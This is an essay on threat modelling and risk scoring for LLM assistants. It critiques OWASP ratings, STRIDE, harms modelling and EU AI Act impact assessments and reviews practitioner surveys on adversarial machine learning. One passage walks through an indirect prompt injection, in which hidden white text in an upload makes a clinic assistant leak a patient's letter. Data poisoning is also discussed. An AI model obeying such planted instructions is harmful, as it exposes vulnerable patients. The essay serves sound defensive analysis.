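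Pankajakshan and colleagues rate the likelihood of prompt injection at 6.75, which is high. They average its technical impact of 3 and business impact of 6 to get 4.5, which is medium. High likelihood and medium impact give a high overall rating. Training data poisoning, in which someone plants a corrupted dataset for the university to download, scores 4.25 for likelihood and 5.5 for impact. Both scores are medium, and so is the overall rating. Pankajakshan and colleagues conclude that the university could work on prompt injection first.

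Averaging the two kinds of impact departs from OWASP's instruction to let business impact take precedence. A business impact of 6 is high, so prompt injection should have been rated critical. Data poisoning, with a business impact of 7, should have been rated high. The order of the threats stays the same, but a manager who funds repairs only for critical risks would have funded one for prompt injection if the ratings had followed OWASP's instruction.

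The confidentiality score is also inconsistent. The written analysis describes the loss as minimal, non-sensitive data, which rates 2 on OWASP's scale. The scoring table describes it as extensive critical data, which rates 7, but gives it 5. Correcting the score to either value would not change the final label, but the difference between the descriptions matters to a student whose family income leaks.

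These scores are for fine-tuning developers, the only group for whom the paper works out a rating. The matrix lists "user harm" as one consequence of prompt injection, but no factor in the calculation measures it. The business impact rating accounts for students only by their number, through the score of 7 for thousands of privacy violations.

### Scoring a leak at the clinic

Suppose, for example, that a man writes to the invented clinic's assistant from his own portal account about his elderly mother and uploads what looks like a list of her symptoms. The page also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to book an appointment and copy her recent letters into the appointment note. As usual, the assistant has read her record, and nobody has to approve the booking. The confirmation, including the note, goes to the son's account, where he can read a letter from a hospital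 social worker reporting that his mother says he is taking her money.

The clinic's security engineer might choose these likelihood scores: 3 for skill (some technical skills), 9 for motive (high reward), 7 for opportunity (some access required), 6 for group size (authenticated users), 3 for discovery (difficult), 5 for exploit (easy), 9 for awareness (public knowledge) and 8 for detection (logged without review). The average is 6.25, so the likelihood is high.

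The technical impact is low, with an average score of 2. One record is a minimal amount of critical data (6), the calendar contains one improper note (1), no service stops (0), and the portal identifies the son (1). The next table gives the business impact, followed by a rating of the mother's losses on the same 0 to 9 scale.

| Factor | The clinic's loss | Score | The mother's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
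| Financial damage | Minor effect on annual profit | 3 | Her son takes more of her income before anyone can stop him | 7 |
| Reputation damage | Loss of major accounts, such as a care home | 4 | Relations break down with the person who looks after her | 9 |
| Non-compliance (for her, physical safety) | Clear violation | 5 | He may threaten or hurt her | 7 |
| Privacy violation | One individual | 3 | The letter reaches the person she most needed to hide it from | 9 |
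| **Average** | | **3.75 (medium)** | | **8 (high)** |

Under OWASP's rule, medium business impact and high likelihood make the threat high overall. If the clinic averaged all eight impact scores, as the 2024 assessment does, the impact would drop to 2.875, which is low, and the threat would be medium. If the clinic rated impact by the mother's loss, the threat would be critical. Nobody has asked the mother, so her scores are also guesses.

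The clinic's business scores would be the same if the letter had been about a sprained ankle. OWASP rates the sensitivity of exposed data under technical impact, which the business average overrides. The privacy factor measures only how many people's data is exposed. If the flaw instead revealed thousands of people's flu vaccination reminders, the privacy score would rise from 3 to 7 and the business average to 4.75, so the reminders would be rated worse than the letter.

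OWASP presents its method as a way to estimate risk to the business. An organisation needs this estimate, and it may indirectly reflect what users lose, because regulators can impose fines and angry customers can leave. It reflects users' losses better when many people suffer the same visible harm. It may miss harm to an elderly woman who depends on her son for her care, because she may never complain.

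OWASP also lets organisations add factors, and suggests loss of human life as one for a military application. The clinic could add harm to the patient as a fifth business factor. But even if that factor scored 9, the average would only reach 4.8, which is still medium. The new factor would have to weigh three times as much as each of the others to bring the average to 6. A separate rating would be simpler. The clinic could record 3.75 for itself and 8 for the patient, and use the higher figure when it decides what to fix. This would be harder to defend to a finance director, but it would show the difference between the two ratings.

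### Tracing a failure to the people it reaches

A reviewer can only rate the mother's loss after noticing that the leak could affect her. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to search for such effects. The inside of the map contains nine properties that an AI system should have, including confidentiality, accuracy and controllability (administrators remain in control of what the system does). The outside contains twenty areas of life and business that a system can affect, such as privacy, physical safety and medical care.

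The map connects the two through specific negative impacts. It lists 36 impacts outside the system: 12 on consumers (who use AI), 13 on non-consumers (who don't), 9 on society and 2 on the provider. It also lists possible causes and defences for each impact.

Some chains of impact are short, as when a loss of confidentiality directly harms privacy, while others take several steps. A prompt injection damages the integrity of the model's output, and administrators then lose control of the system. This lets the attacker produce disinformation, which may influence people who have never used the system. Kato and colleagues also include harm from systems that work properly. A model that writes accurate code and is always available can help someone write malware, and the malware's victims may lose money without having used the model.

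In the clinic's case, the mother is a non-consumer. The map links leaked personal information to privacy and psychological harm, so it would prompt a reviewer to consider her distress, which the OWASP business factors omit. It doesn't link such a leak directly to physical harm. The reviewer could still identify that risk, because the son's hidden instruction also undermines controllability, which the map links to physical harm. The map also lists eight of the nine properties as causes of damage to medical care, leaving out only confidentiality. This seems a mistake, since patients who fear leaks may tell their doctors less.

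Kato and colleagues acknowledge that the map does not show how severe an impact is and that its groups are broad. The consumer group covers any person or organisation that uses AI, so it includes the clinic, its receptionist and the son. They sorted the impacts by hand from papers and guidelines. In a basic trial, they gave GPT-4.1 a list of impacts and a news article about AI in cyber attacks. The model selected four inside properties and two outside areas. Kato and colleagues considered one of these, the principle that AI should benefit humans, less obvious from the article. The trial is very little evidence that a review team would find more harms with the map than without it.

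### Locating the threat in a healthcare system

The map also doesn't show which part of a particular system might fail. Nagaraja and Bahsi similarly criticize the 2024 stakeholder matrix for sorting threats by group without tying them to components. Their own healthcare model ties threats to components well. It would place the son's attack in the LLM process, under indirect prompt injection, and highlight the flows that bring in outside text. They also describe a variant in which an attacker tricks a user into delivering the attack by pasting a malicious prompt.

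Nagaraja and Bahsi adapted an open-source assistant that reaches its model through an outside API. In a change that favours patients, they instead run a ready-made model on the healthcare organisation's own infrastructure to keep sensitive data there. They also keep the patient database inside the system's boundary, although the original design treated healthcare platforms as external.

The model describes people in much less detail than software. Patients and doctors share a single box called "User". The threats listed under it include stolen accounts, reused passwords and staff who misuse their access, so the box mostly shows how an attacker could get in. The same failure can harm doctors and patients very differently. When the system slows down, the doctor loses time and the patient may miss treatment. The shared box also can't show that the son's message draws on his mother's record.

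Nagaraja and Bahsi give no risk scores and say they did not carry out a complete privacy analysis. They say it omits linkability (whether someone can connect separate pieces of data about a person) and identifiability (whether the data reveals who the person is). They recommend methods such as LINDDUN, a privacy threat framework, for both. A clinic that adopted their diagram would therefore know where to put a filter, but would need other work to decide which patients most needed it.

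### Starting from people's circumstances

Human-centred threat modelling studies how individuals or communities perceive and manage risks to themselves. An earlier review of 78 papers divided the work into four parts: the context in which people live, the threats they identify, the ways they protect themselves, and a joint reflection on what works. Researchers treat participants as the experts on their own risks, whereas in a STRIDE analysis the security engineer is the expert and examines what could happen to a data flow. The harm may be physical, emotional or social as well as technical.

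For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who do this kind of threat modeling. Eight were senior, nine were mid-career and six were junior, and eighteen worked at academic institutions. All were based in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany or Canada. The interviews lasted 39 minutes on average. Two researchers coded the transcripts together, and the team sent a draft to all the interviewees for correction.

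The interviewees spent a lot of time on preparation, which they called groundwork. Some started with a community, got to know its members through local organisations, and learned how they talked about danger. Others started with a technology, and some of them bought the devices to see how they behaved. Several warned against deciding in advance what the problem was. One remarked that when researchers identify the threats themselves, they forget that "participants' own views of which threats are important may be different."

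The wording of questions mattered too. One interviewee had asked people what privacy meant to them and got almost nothing, although those people had just spent half an hour describing how they protected it. Researchers learned more by asking about bad experiences, uncomfortable situations or what people disliked about a system. At the clinic, a reviewer could ask older patients who helps them with the portal and whether their records contain anything that person shouldn't see, and several might mention a son or daughter. Asking the same patients about indirect prompt injection would probably reveal nothing.

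The approach can also help rate risks. One interviewee told Usman and colleagues that researchers already know roughly what risks well-studied groups face, and that the open question is which of these are more severe, likely or common for those groups. The OWASP formula is meant to estimate the same quantities, but here the estimate would start from the people who bear the loss.

Asking people about threats also has weaknesses. Some participants in one study didn't know that their smart TVs were connected to the internet, so they could hardly name the resulting threats. A researcher who explained the danger risked influencing their answers. Similarly, a patient who doesn't know that an LLM reads her letters can't be expected to foresee hidden instructions. Usman and colleagues conclude that participants and researchers should work together, since each can miss what the other knows.

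The method is also slow, and its results can be hard to hand over to engineers. One interviewee worked with a cryptographer to diagram the threats that users reported across devices and data flows, but they gave up because they could not make the diagram both accurate and meaningful. Other interviewees doubted whether findings from one community or organisation would apply elsewhere. A company that releases a new feature every month could not repeat this work each time, though it might reuse what it had learned about its users.

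The evidence for the approach is modest. Usman and colleagues asked researchers, some of whom they knew personally, to describe their own work, and did not interview the communities. They note that the field has no standard way of reporting what happens after a study, which makes it hard to tell whether the approach improves security. The study is good evidence of how experienced researchers find out about threats to people, but it doesn't compare their results with those of a STRIDE analysis, and it wasn't about LLM systems.

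### Who gives the score

A risk score depends on choices that reasonable people would make differently, even if two decimal places make it look like a measurement. If the clinic's engineer thought that the son had only a possible reward to gain, the motive score would fall from 9 to 4. The likelihood would drop to 5.625, which is medium, and the overall rating would go from high to medium, changing the clinic's priorities.

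Moia and colleagues scored 52 threats with both the OWASP method and version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used standard for rating software flaws. The two methods gave different labels for 23 of the threats. The theft of users' data was rated high under OWASP and low under CVSS. Its OWASP score included 15 points for technical impact, but only 6 of these were for lost confidentiality, and the other 9 were because nobody could trace the attacker.

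The methods measure somewhat different things, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that either is wrong. Moia and colleagues call the scores their own interpretations, although they don't expect the scores to vary much with the information now available. They also left out business impact because it differs between companies. Their comparison therefore can't show how well either method reflects what users lose. Records of real incidents could correct some guesses about likelihood, but records with only the number of exposed accounts would have the same weakness as the privacy factor.

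OWASP recommends adjusting the scores until they match the ratings of a team of experts, which should make the results more consistent. But if nobody on the team knows the patients, the adjusted formula will reproduce whatever the team overlooked.

Threats are hard to rate for "end users" as a single group because the group is so mixed. At a university, it might include a student who worries about her family's income becoming known and a lecturer who wants quick answers about timetables. An average of their losses would describe neither of them. A clinic would do better to rate a few specific situations, such as a patient whose relative handles her messages, a teenager using a parent's account, or someone who cannot read the replies without help. This takes longer, but reviewers would then identify the people a leak could harm before it happened.

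Even a careful rating of this kind is someone else's judgement of the mother's risk. Neither the 2024 assessment nor the review by Moia and colleagues reports asking end users to score anything. The mother might rate the risk differently from the reviewers. She might value the portal because her son books her appointments through it, and might rather keep that letter out of the assistant's reach than lose his help. If the clinic scored her loss at 8 and shut relatives out of the portal, it would protect her from one danger but might leave her without a doctor's appointment.

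Usman and colleagues report that researchers who cannot easily reach the people they study sometimes speak to proxies, such as case managers instead of migrants, or parents and teachers instead of children. This can spare vulnerable people some distress, but proxies have their own interests. At this clinic, the obvious proxy for an elderly patient would be the son who already writes her messages.

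## How ethical harm enters a security review

A team can only rate the harms it has listed, and a list made with STRIDE alone will miss some serious ones. Three events at the fictional clinic show these gaps.

A woman has left a violent partner who still knows her patient portal password. He sends a message in her name asking when her next hospital visit is. The assistant finds the date in a letter in her record and drafts a reply. A staff member approves it because the question looks ordinary, and her former partner learns where she will be and when.

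Another patient, who takes a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The combination can cause serious bleeding. The assistant has read her record, which lists the blood thinner, but its draft says ibuprofen is fine, and a busy nurse sends it.

A man who knows little English writes that his chest is "heavy when go stairs, two day". The assistant treats this as a minor complaint and books a routine appointment for three weeks later. When a fluent writer describes the same symptoms, the assistant drafts advice to get help at once.

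### What STRIDE catches

Each of the six STRIDE categories describes the loss of a security property, such as authentication in the case of spoofing.

The former partner's message is spoofing, and it leads to information disclosure. A reviewer who checks the flow from the patient to the portal against STRIDE's six categories should find it, but would not learn from them that the impostor is violent.

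The ibuprofen reply breaks none of the six properties. The right person asked, her record was intact, nobody else saw the answer, and the service was running. If someone had caused the same reply by deleting the blood thinner from her record, STRIDE would have covered it as tampering. The patient may bleed in either case, but the category depends on how the error came about.

The man's late appointment also falls outside STRIDE. An attack that delayed everybody's appointments would be denial of service, but STRIDE has no category for a service that works worse for some people than for others. The late appointment is also harder to notice than the ibuprofen mistake. A nurse can spot that mistake by checking one draft against the record, but a routine appointment for a vague complaint can look reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares how the assistant treats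 many messages.

### Harms modelling

Several methods prompt people to look for ethical harms, though an experienced reviewer may notice them anyway. One is harms modelling, which Microsoft describes as an informal framework for product teams and compares to security threat modelling. It covers injuries, denial of consequential services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of democratic and societal structures.

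The team starts by describing what the system is for and whom it affects, including people who never use it. It then works through the types of harm in each area. Microsoft's *Types of harm* gives a description, questions to consider and an example for each type. The team judges how severe each harm would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it is and how often it would happen. The resulting list of possible harms and judgements helps the team decide what to change.

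Two types of physical injury apply closely to the clinic. One is over-reliance on safety features, and one question for the team is how the technology could reduce appropriate human oversight. Microsoft gives the example of a healthcare agent that misdiagnoses an illness and causes unnecessary treatment. At the clinic, the team should consider the nurse who checks the drafts. After two hundred correct drafts, she may stop opening the record, and the safeguard shown on the clinic's diagram would no longer work. The other is inadequate fail-safes, which includes testing with too narrow a range of users. This would apply if the clinic had tested the assistant only on tidy messages written by its own engineers.

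Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* is written for technology builders, which limits the harms they can find with its method. Builders can explain how an interface might discourage users from checking, but they are less likely to know how many drafts a nurse works through on a Monday morning.

### Consequence scanning

Consequence scanning is a lighter method that Doteveryone, a British think tank, published in 2019 for teams that release software in short cycles. While planning a product or feature, the team meets to identify its possible intended and unintended consequences, and to decide which positive ones to focus on and which ones to mitigate.

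People write down consequences, read them out and group them. They then sort the consequences by whether the team can act on them, only influence them or only monitor them. This produces a log the team can revisit when it plans the next feature. The log works best with a name beside each entry.

Suppose the clinic holds such a meeting before it lets the assistant book appointments without approval. The intended consequence is that patients can book at night, when nobody answers the phone. A receptionist adds that she asks callers who struggle with English to repeat themselves, and that nobody will do this once the assistant does the booking. The team can act on her point by sending unclear messages about symptoms to reception, try to influence how the outside provider trains the model, and monitor how long patients who need interpreters wait for appointments. Without the receptionist, the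 team might have logged little besides the night-time bookings.

### The ethical matrix

An ethical matrix is a table that shows who could suffer from which problem. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, trace it to the assessment of biotechnology in food production, where its columns were the general concerns of well-being, autonomy and fairness. In the data science version they describe, the rows list stakeholders, the columns list problematic behaviours of the system or the design choices behind them, and the cells list the harms.

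The team begins by listing everyone who builds, runs or uses the system, and everyone it affects. Tantalaki and colleagues stress the need to include passive stakeholders, who play no part in developing or operating the system but may suffer badly from it. The team then lists the behaviours, works out what each would do to each stakeholder, and marks the cells that require action. A small matrix for the clinic might look like this:

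| | Gives details from a record to an impostor | Gives wrong advice about a medicine | Underrates symptoms described in poor English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A violent former partner learns where she will be | Serious bleeding | Late treatment, and a reason to stop writing to the clinic |
| Child whose parent writes for them | Someone outside the family learns about the child's health | A wrong dose that the child cannot question | The parent's English determines how soon the child sees a doctor |
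| Staff who check drafts | Blame for approving an ordinary-looking reply | Blame for missing one error among hundreds of drafts | No chance to correct a booking that needs no approval |
| Clinic | A breach of confidentiality | A negligence claim | A complaint of discrimination |

The staff row points to a fix that the patients' row does not. The clinic could require approval for any booking that mentions symptoms, so that a nurse would at least see the man's message. The child's row shows that the language problem can affect someone who speaks perfect English.

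Tantalaki and colleagues use an existing list of five types of harm for the cells. The man's late appointment is a quality-of-service harm, because the system works worse for people like him, and an allocative harm, because he loses timely access to healthcare. The other types are interpersonal harm, such as a loss of privacy or control, representational harm, such as stereotyping, and harm to society.

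They use biases as the columns, which helps a team trace a harm to its source. If the provider trained the model on few messages like the man's, the source is representation bias. If the test messages did not resemble those of the clinic's real patients, it is evaluation bias. If the clinic let a tool designed to help receptionists book appointments by itself, it is deployment bias. The provider would need to fix the first problem, the tester the second and the product owner the third.

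A matrix is weak at setting priorities because it gives a complaint and a haemorrhage cells of the same size and does not show how likely either is.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment can include the results of all these methods. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, write that it covers an AI system's potential benefits as well as risks and mitigations. They divide the team's work into three stages: thinking of impacts, grouping and organising them, and deciding on mitigations. They also point out that free discussion can suppress ideas, because people have to wait their turn and may fear being judged. This seems a real danger when a receptionist has to contradict a doctor, so the clinic could ask everyone to write down their concerns before anyone speaks.

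Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* is an example of the resulting document. For each intended use, the team assesses how the system would solve the problem and lists the stakeholders and the potential benefits and harms to each. In a guide to the template, Microsoft tells teams to invite members with different expertise and identifies the parts that require teamwork, including intended uses, stakeholders, fairness and adverse impacts. Microsoft also encourages detail so that later reviewers can understand the problems and suggest solutions.

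A STRIDE analysis does not account for benefits, so removing a feature always looks safe. The man with little English may prefer the portal to the telephone because it lets him use a dictionary and take his time. If the clinic responded to his late appointment by making people like him phone instead, it could leave them worse off.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will soon require some organisations to assess how certain high-risk AI systems could affect people's rights before first using them. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must carry out this fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), rather than the company that built it.

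The European Commission's *Article 27*, an entry in its online guide to the Act, lists the deployers concerned: public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The Commission's *Recital 96* mentions healthcare as an area where private entities may provide public services, so a private clinic could qualify.

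The system must also be high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, though Article 27 exempts one area on that list, critical infrastructure. Annex III covers, for example, systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. An assistant that drafts replies and books ordinary appointments probably falls outside it. If the assistant's advice about medicines made it a medical device, it could be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products, but Article 27 does not apply to systems that are high-risk only for that reason. The clinic might therefore not have to carry out a FRIA, even though its assistant could give the ibuprofen advice.

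Suppose, however, that the clinic opens an emergency department and uses the assistant to decide whom a doctor sees first. Article 27 would then apply, and the assessment would need six elements:

| Required content | What the clinic might write |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | The assistant reads each patient's description of the problem and ranks the queue |
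| How long and how often it will use the system | Day and night for two years, with about eighty patients a day |
| The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Emergency patients, especially children, people too ill to write and people with little English |
| The specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account | The assistant ranks a heart attack as minor because the description is unclear |
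| Human oversight | A nurse sees everyone within ten minutes and can change the order |
| Measures if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Nurses take over the ranking, a named doctor investigates, and patients can complain in their own language |

The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a questionnaire template that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. The deployer must also update the information when circumstances change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities and divides the work into five phases.

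The clinic could fill in all six elements without speaking to a patient. The recital suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis of public bodies' duties, argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard, which would leave national authorities free to examine a system more rigorously.

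The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the duties for Annex III systems, including those in Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, but that date does not affect the FRIA. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records the Omnibus's publication on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives 27 July as the day it entered into force.

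Systems in service before December 2027 come under the duties only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that introduced its triage assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it without a FRIA until the design changed significantly.

The Omnibus also affects how the FRIA relates to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. If the DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the FRIA. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine campaign groups accept this where the two assessments overlap, but they fear some deployers will claim that the DPIA covers everything and skip the rest of the FRIA. They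 say that most organisations concentrate on data security in a DPIA, although a good one should consider all fundamental rights. Some harms do not involve personal data and result from the automation itself or the system's design.

### One review or two

The campaign groups are worried about two legal documents, but an organisation faces a similar choice when it plans its own reviews. Security staff and people who speak for users or ethics could assess the assistant together or separately.

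One reason for security and ethics reviewers to work together is that they can use the same diagram of the system. The security team's diagram shows that bookings take effect without approval, which makes the man's late appointment so dangerous. An ethics reviewer with only a product description might never learn this, and two teams that draw the system separately will eventually have different diagrams. The teams could share a diagram without meeting, but a social worker may need someone to explain it, and her questions may show that it is wrong.

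The fixes are harder to separate. To stop the former partner, the security engineer might require a code from a phone app at every login, which would also lock out patients without smartphones. A filter that blocks strangely worded messages as possible prompt injections might most often block people with poor English. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites similar conflicts from published research, such as methods for reducing toxic language that have biased models against marginalised groups, and the ways in which making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Two teams with separate lists could each approve a fix that causes a problem for the other. Supporters of separate reviews would suggest that a product owner compare the lists, but the product owner would need to know a good deal about both subjects to notice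 that a login code makes the portal less accessible.

A joint review also suits attacks that cause ethical harm. In the former partner's case, an engineer sees a stolen password and one exposed record, while a social worker sees a woman in danger. If they worked separately, each might reasonably leave the case to the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this risk when research communities divide the work neatly, because problems that belong partly to both can go unaddressed. Separate teams can agree to pass such cases on, but they can only pass on the ones they recognise.

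Critics of joint reviews can object that security staff lack the competence to judge many harms. An engineer has no special ability to tell whether two medicines are dangerous together or whether a reply would humiliate its reader. If ethics becomes one item on the security team's agenda, the organisation may record an ethical review that nobody competent carried out. EDRi describes much the same drift in data protection, where a broad assessment shrinks to the part its authors know best, though it gives no figures and security reviews may differ. The reply is that a joint review should bring in a pharmacist instead of asking the engineer to act as one, which is a good answer only if the pharmacist has time to come and the others listen to her.

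A joint list does not need a combined score, so it can include harms that critics may say are too different to fit on one scale. It is hard to say how many hours without the portal are as bad as one patient's humiliation, and a combined score would hide that moral judgement. The clinic can keep the patient's rating separate from its own, as with the leaked letter, and can set conditions that no other advantage outweighs, such as a maximum share of dangerous drug combinations that the assistant may miss in testing. Separate reviews would still involve comparing harms, because if the clinic has only one engineer free next week, whoever assigns her a task ranks the harms, perhaps without explaining how.

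The objection about deadlines is more practical, because a tester can often demonstrate a security flaw in a few minutes, while showing that the assistant underrates messages in poor English takes longer. Suppose the assistant recognises 90 per cent of urgent messages in fluent English and 80 per cent of those in poor English. With twenty messages of each kind, this gap could easily be due to chance. With two hundred of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but someone has to collect the messages and a doctor has to judge them. If the release is on Friday, the people at a joint meeting may decide to fix the login and postpone the language test indefinitely.

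A separate ethics review can have its own timetable, which protects slow ethical work. Supporters of a joint review reply that managers can ignore a separate ethics report, but may already have to wait for security approval before releasing a product. The outcome probably depends less on the number of reviews than on whether the person who raises the harm can delay the release.

AI research is divided in a related way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, a field that includes work on attacks against models. A language model scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of the papers with full text available, 95.4 per cent were classed as disengaged. Only 59 papers scored highly on both measures. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent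 of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

None of those 59 papers dealt with robustness against attacks, while about 20 per cent of the disengaged papers did. The two fields overlap mostly on values and governance, so a review team is unlikely to find many ready-made methods in this literature that combine technical defences with ethical questions.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but a narrow technical paper with no reason to mention ethics gets the same low scores, so the figure of 95.4 per cent suggests more hostility than there is. They checked 272 of the model's classifications and at first agreed with them only moderately. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement was not fully independent.

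More importantly, the study measured the content of papers. It did not examine company reviews or who worked with whom, so it can't show whether security engineers and ethics staff in the same company work closely or never meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't recommend always combining the fields, because separate communities can pursue different lines of inquiry without diluting them.

Reviewers who know different things are likely to find more problems if they search separately before comparing results. But their fixes affect the same system, so they need one diagram, one list of fixes and a joint discussion before release. At the clinic, a pharmacist and a receptionist could fill in the ethical matrix before seeing the engineer's STRIDE list, and all three could then go through the proposed fixes together. A clinic with eight employees will probably hold only one meeting. The staff should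 discuss the matrix first so that the login problem doesn't take up the whole hour.

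## What security, machine-learning and product staff know, and how teams close the gaps

A pharmacist and a security engineer can correct each other's fixes only if each understands the other. Since at least 2020, researchers have asked security and machine-learning staff how much they know about where their fields overlap. Most of the questions concern adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. This research rarely includes product owners or end users, and most of it predates today's LLM products.

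### Studies from 2020 to 2023

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who could be the same person in a small organisation. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity, so the group should have been better prepared than most. Yet only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

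Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten answers named data poisoning and six named model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Only two named adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model misreads them. Academic research has had nearly the opposite priorities. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research into attacks deals with altered inputs of this kind, while practitioners worry about poisoning and theft. (The 2020 figures need some care. The introduction says that 25 of 28 organisations lacked tools, which conflicts with the paper's own table, and the answers about the worst attack add up to 29.)

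Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, analysed 83 questionnaires completed online between July and October 2020. The questionnaire described four attacks and 14 protective practices, and asked respondents whether they knew each one. Boenisch and colleagues combined 13 of these 18 items into an awareness score from 0 to 1. They call the median of 0.39 relatively low, but the scale can't really show this, because 0 and 1 represent the least and most aware people in the sample. It is easier to interpret the finding that 24 per cent had never heard of any of the four attacks, although the questionnaire explained each one briefly.

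Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning (a correlation of 0.36). It was also higher among people who developed their own models or tools than those who only applied existing libraries. Academic level and company size made no significant difference. About 65 per cent of respondents called securing their models important or very important, but this opinion was almost unrelated to how much they knew. Only 25 of the 83 had learned about the subject at university, while 61 had learned through practice and 56 had taught themselves.

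Knowing the academic terms and being able to defend a system are different things. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a study based on fifteen interviews, thirteen interviewees mentioned a defence, and all thirteen included a conventional one, such as passwords or encryption. Eight also mentioned a defence specific to machine learning, but interviewees often had these in their pipelines without thinking of them as security. One interviewee had seen ordinary criminals exploit gaps in an AI system for fraud, probably without knowing that the research field existed. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that their prior knowledge of the subject influenced how they saw the threats.

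In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) studied why companies don't defend their machine-learning systems against attacks. They interviewed 21 data scientists, data engineers and people in similar jobs, for 80 minutes on average. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence.

This is partly because nobody had required them to learn about attacks on models. Company training covered passwords and phishing, and no one had come across these attacks in a compliance course. Three people had come across them at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in detail. Only one interviewee tested models for such attacks before release, and none watched for them afterwards.

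Even those who wanted to act faced obstacles in their own organisations. One said that their team and the security team lived in "two different sets of worlds" and had never worked on a project together. Several did not know who was responsible for protecting a model and assumed it was the security staff, a web developer or the owner of the company. Others said that projects were too short, that experts cost too much, or that a client such as a bank would not accept the loss of accuracy that some defences cause.

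### What self-reports leave open

Boenisch and colleagues told people in advance that the survey was about security and privacy, and did not pay them. People who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to finish it, so awareness among practitioners in general may have been even lower. Mink and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving security out of their advertisement, but they recruited through a freelancing platform, where data scientists tend to be young and male. Their "nearly half" is a share of 21 people, and they did not set out to measure how common anything was.

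Self-reports also cannot establish how safe a system is, however large the sample. Staff may mistakenly believe that a model is safe, or may check every dataset carefully without ever having heard of data poisoning. These studies questioned staff but did not test their systems, so they cannot show whether knowledgeable staff build safer systems.

The findings are also ageing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* still describes practitioners' awareness as generally low in 2025, but it relies on earlier studies, including the 2020 survey. Prompt injection has been widely publicised since then, so staff who build LLM assistants today may well know more about it than people in 2020 knew about poisoning, though these studies can't confirm that.

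### A comparison of professionals and students

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports two small studies. In the first, 12 professionals in security or machine learning filled in a ten-minute online survey for five dollars. Kakkad and colleagues recruited them through posters at a March 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through an alumni message board at their university, so the answers are probably older than the publication date suggests.

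In the second study, 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security puzzles whose solution reveals a hidden "flag". They received 50 dollars for an hour and answered questions before and after. Kakkad and colleagues tested seven hypotheses across the two studies:

| Group | Hypothesis | Reported result | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
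| Professionals | Background in security, machine learning or privacy influences concern about attacks | Partly supported | Six comparisons among 12 people |
| Professionals | They use CTF platforms to learn about attacks | Not supported | Nobody mentioned them as a source |
| Professionals | Company security policies follow good practice for such attacks | Not supported | Five of 12 had met a vulnerability in a machine-learning project |
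| Professionals | Time, ethics and money matter when organisations adopt security practices | Consistent with the answers | Ratings of ethics, convenience and money |
| Professionals | Accuracy, time and model performance matter too | Consistent with the answers | 68 per cent expected the larger effect to be on accuracy, 16 per cent each on time and performance |
| Students | Educational background is linked to a preference for learning through CTFs | Supported | A comparison across five fields of study |
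| Students | Earlier use of CTFs is linked to that preference | Not supported | Fourteen of 15 had used them before |

Kakkad and colleagues conclude that concern is linked to security experience, security education and privacy education, but not to a background in machine learning. This result matters most here because it would be a reason to teach security to machine-learning staff, but the appendix does not support it.

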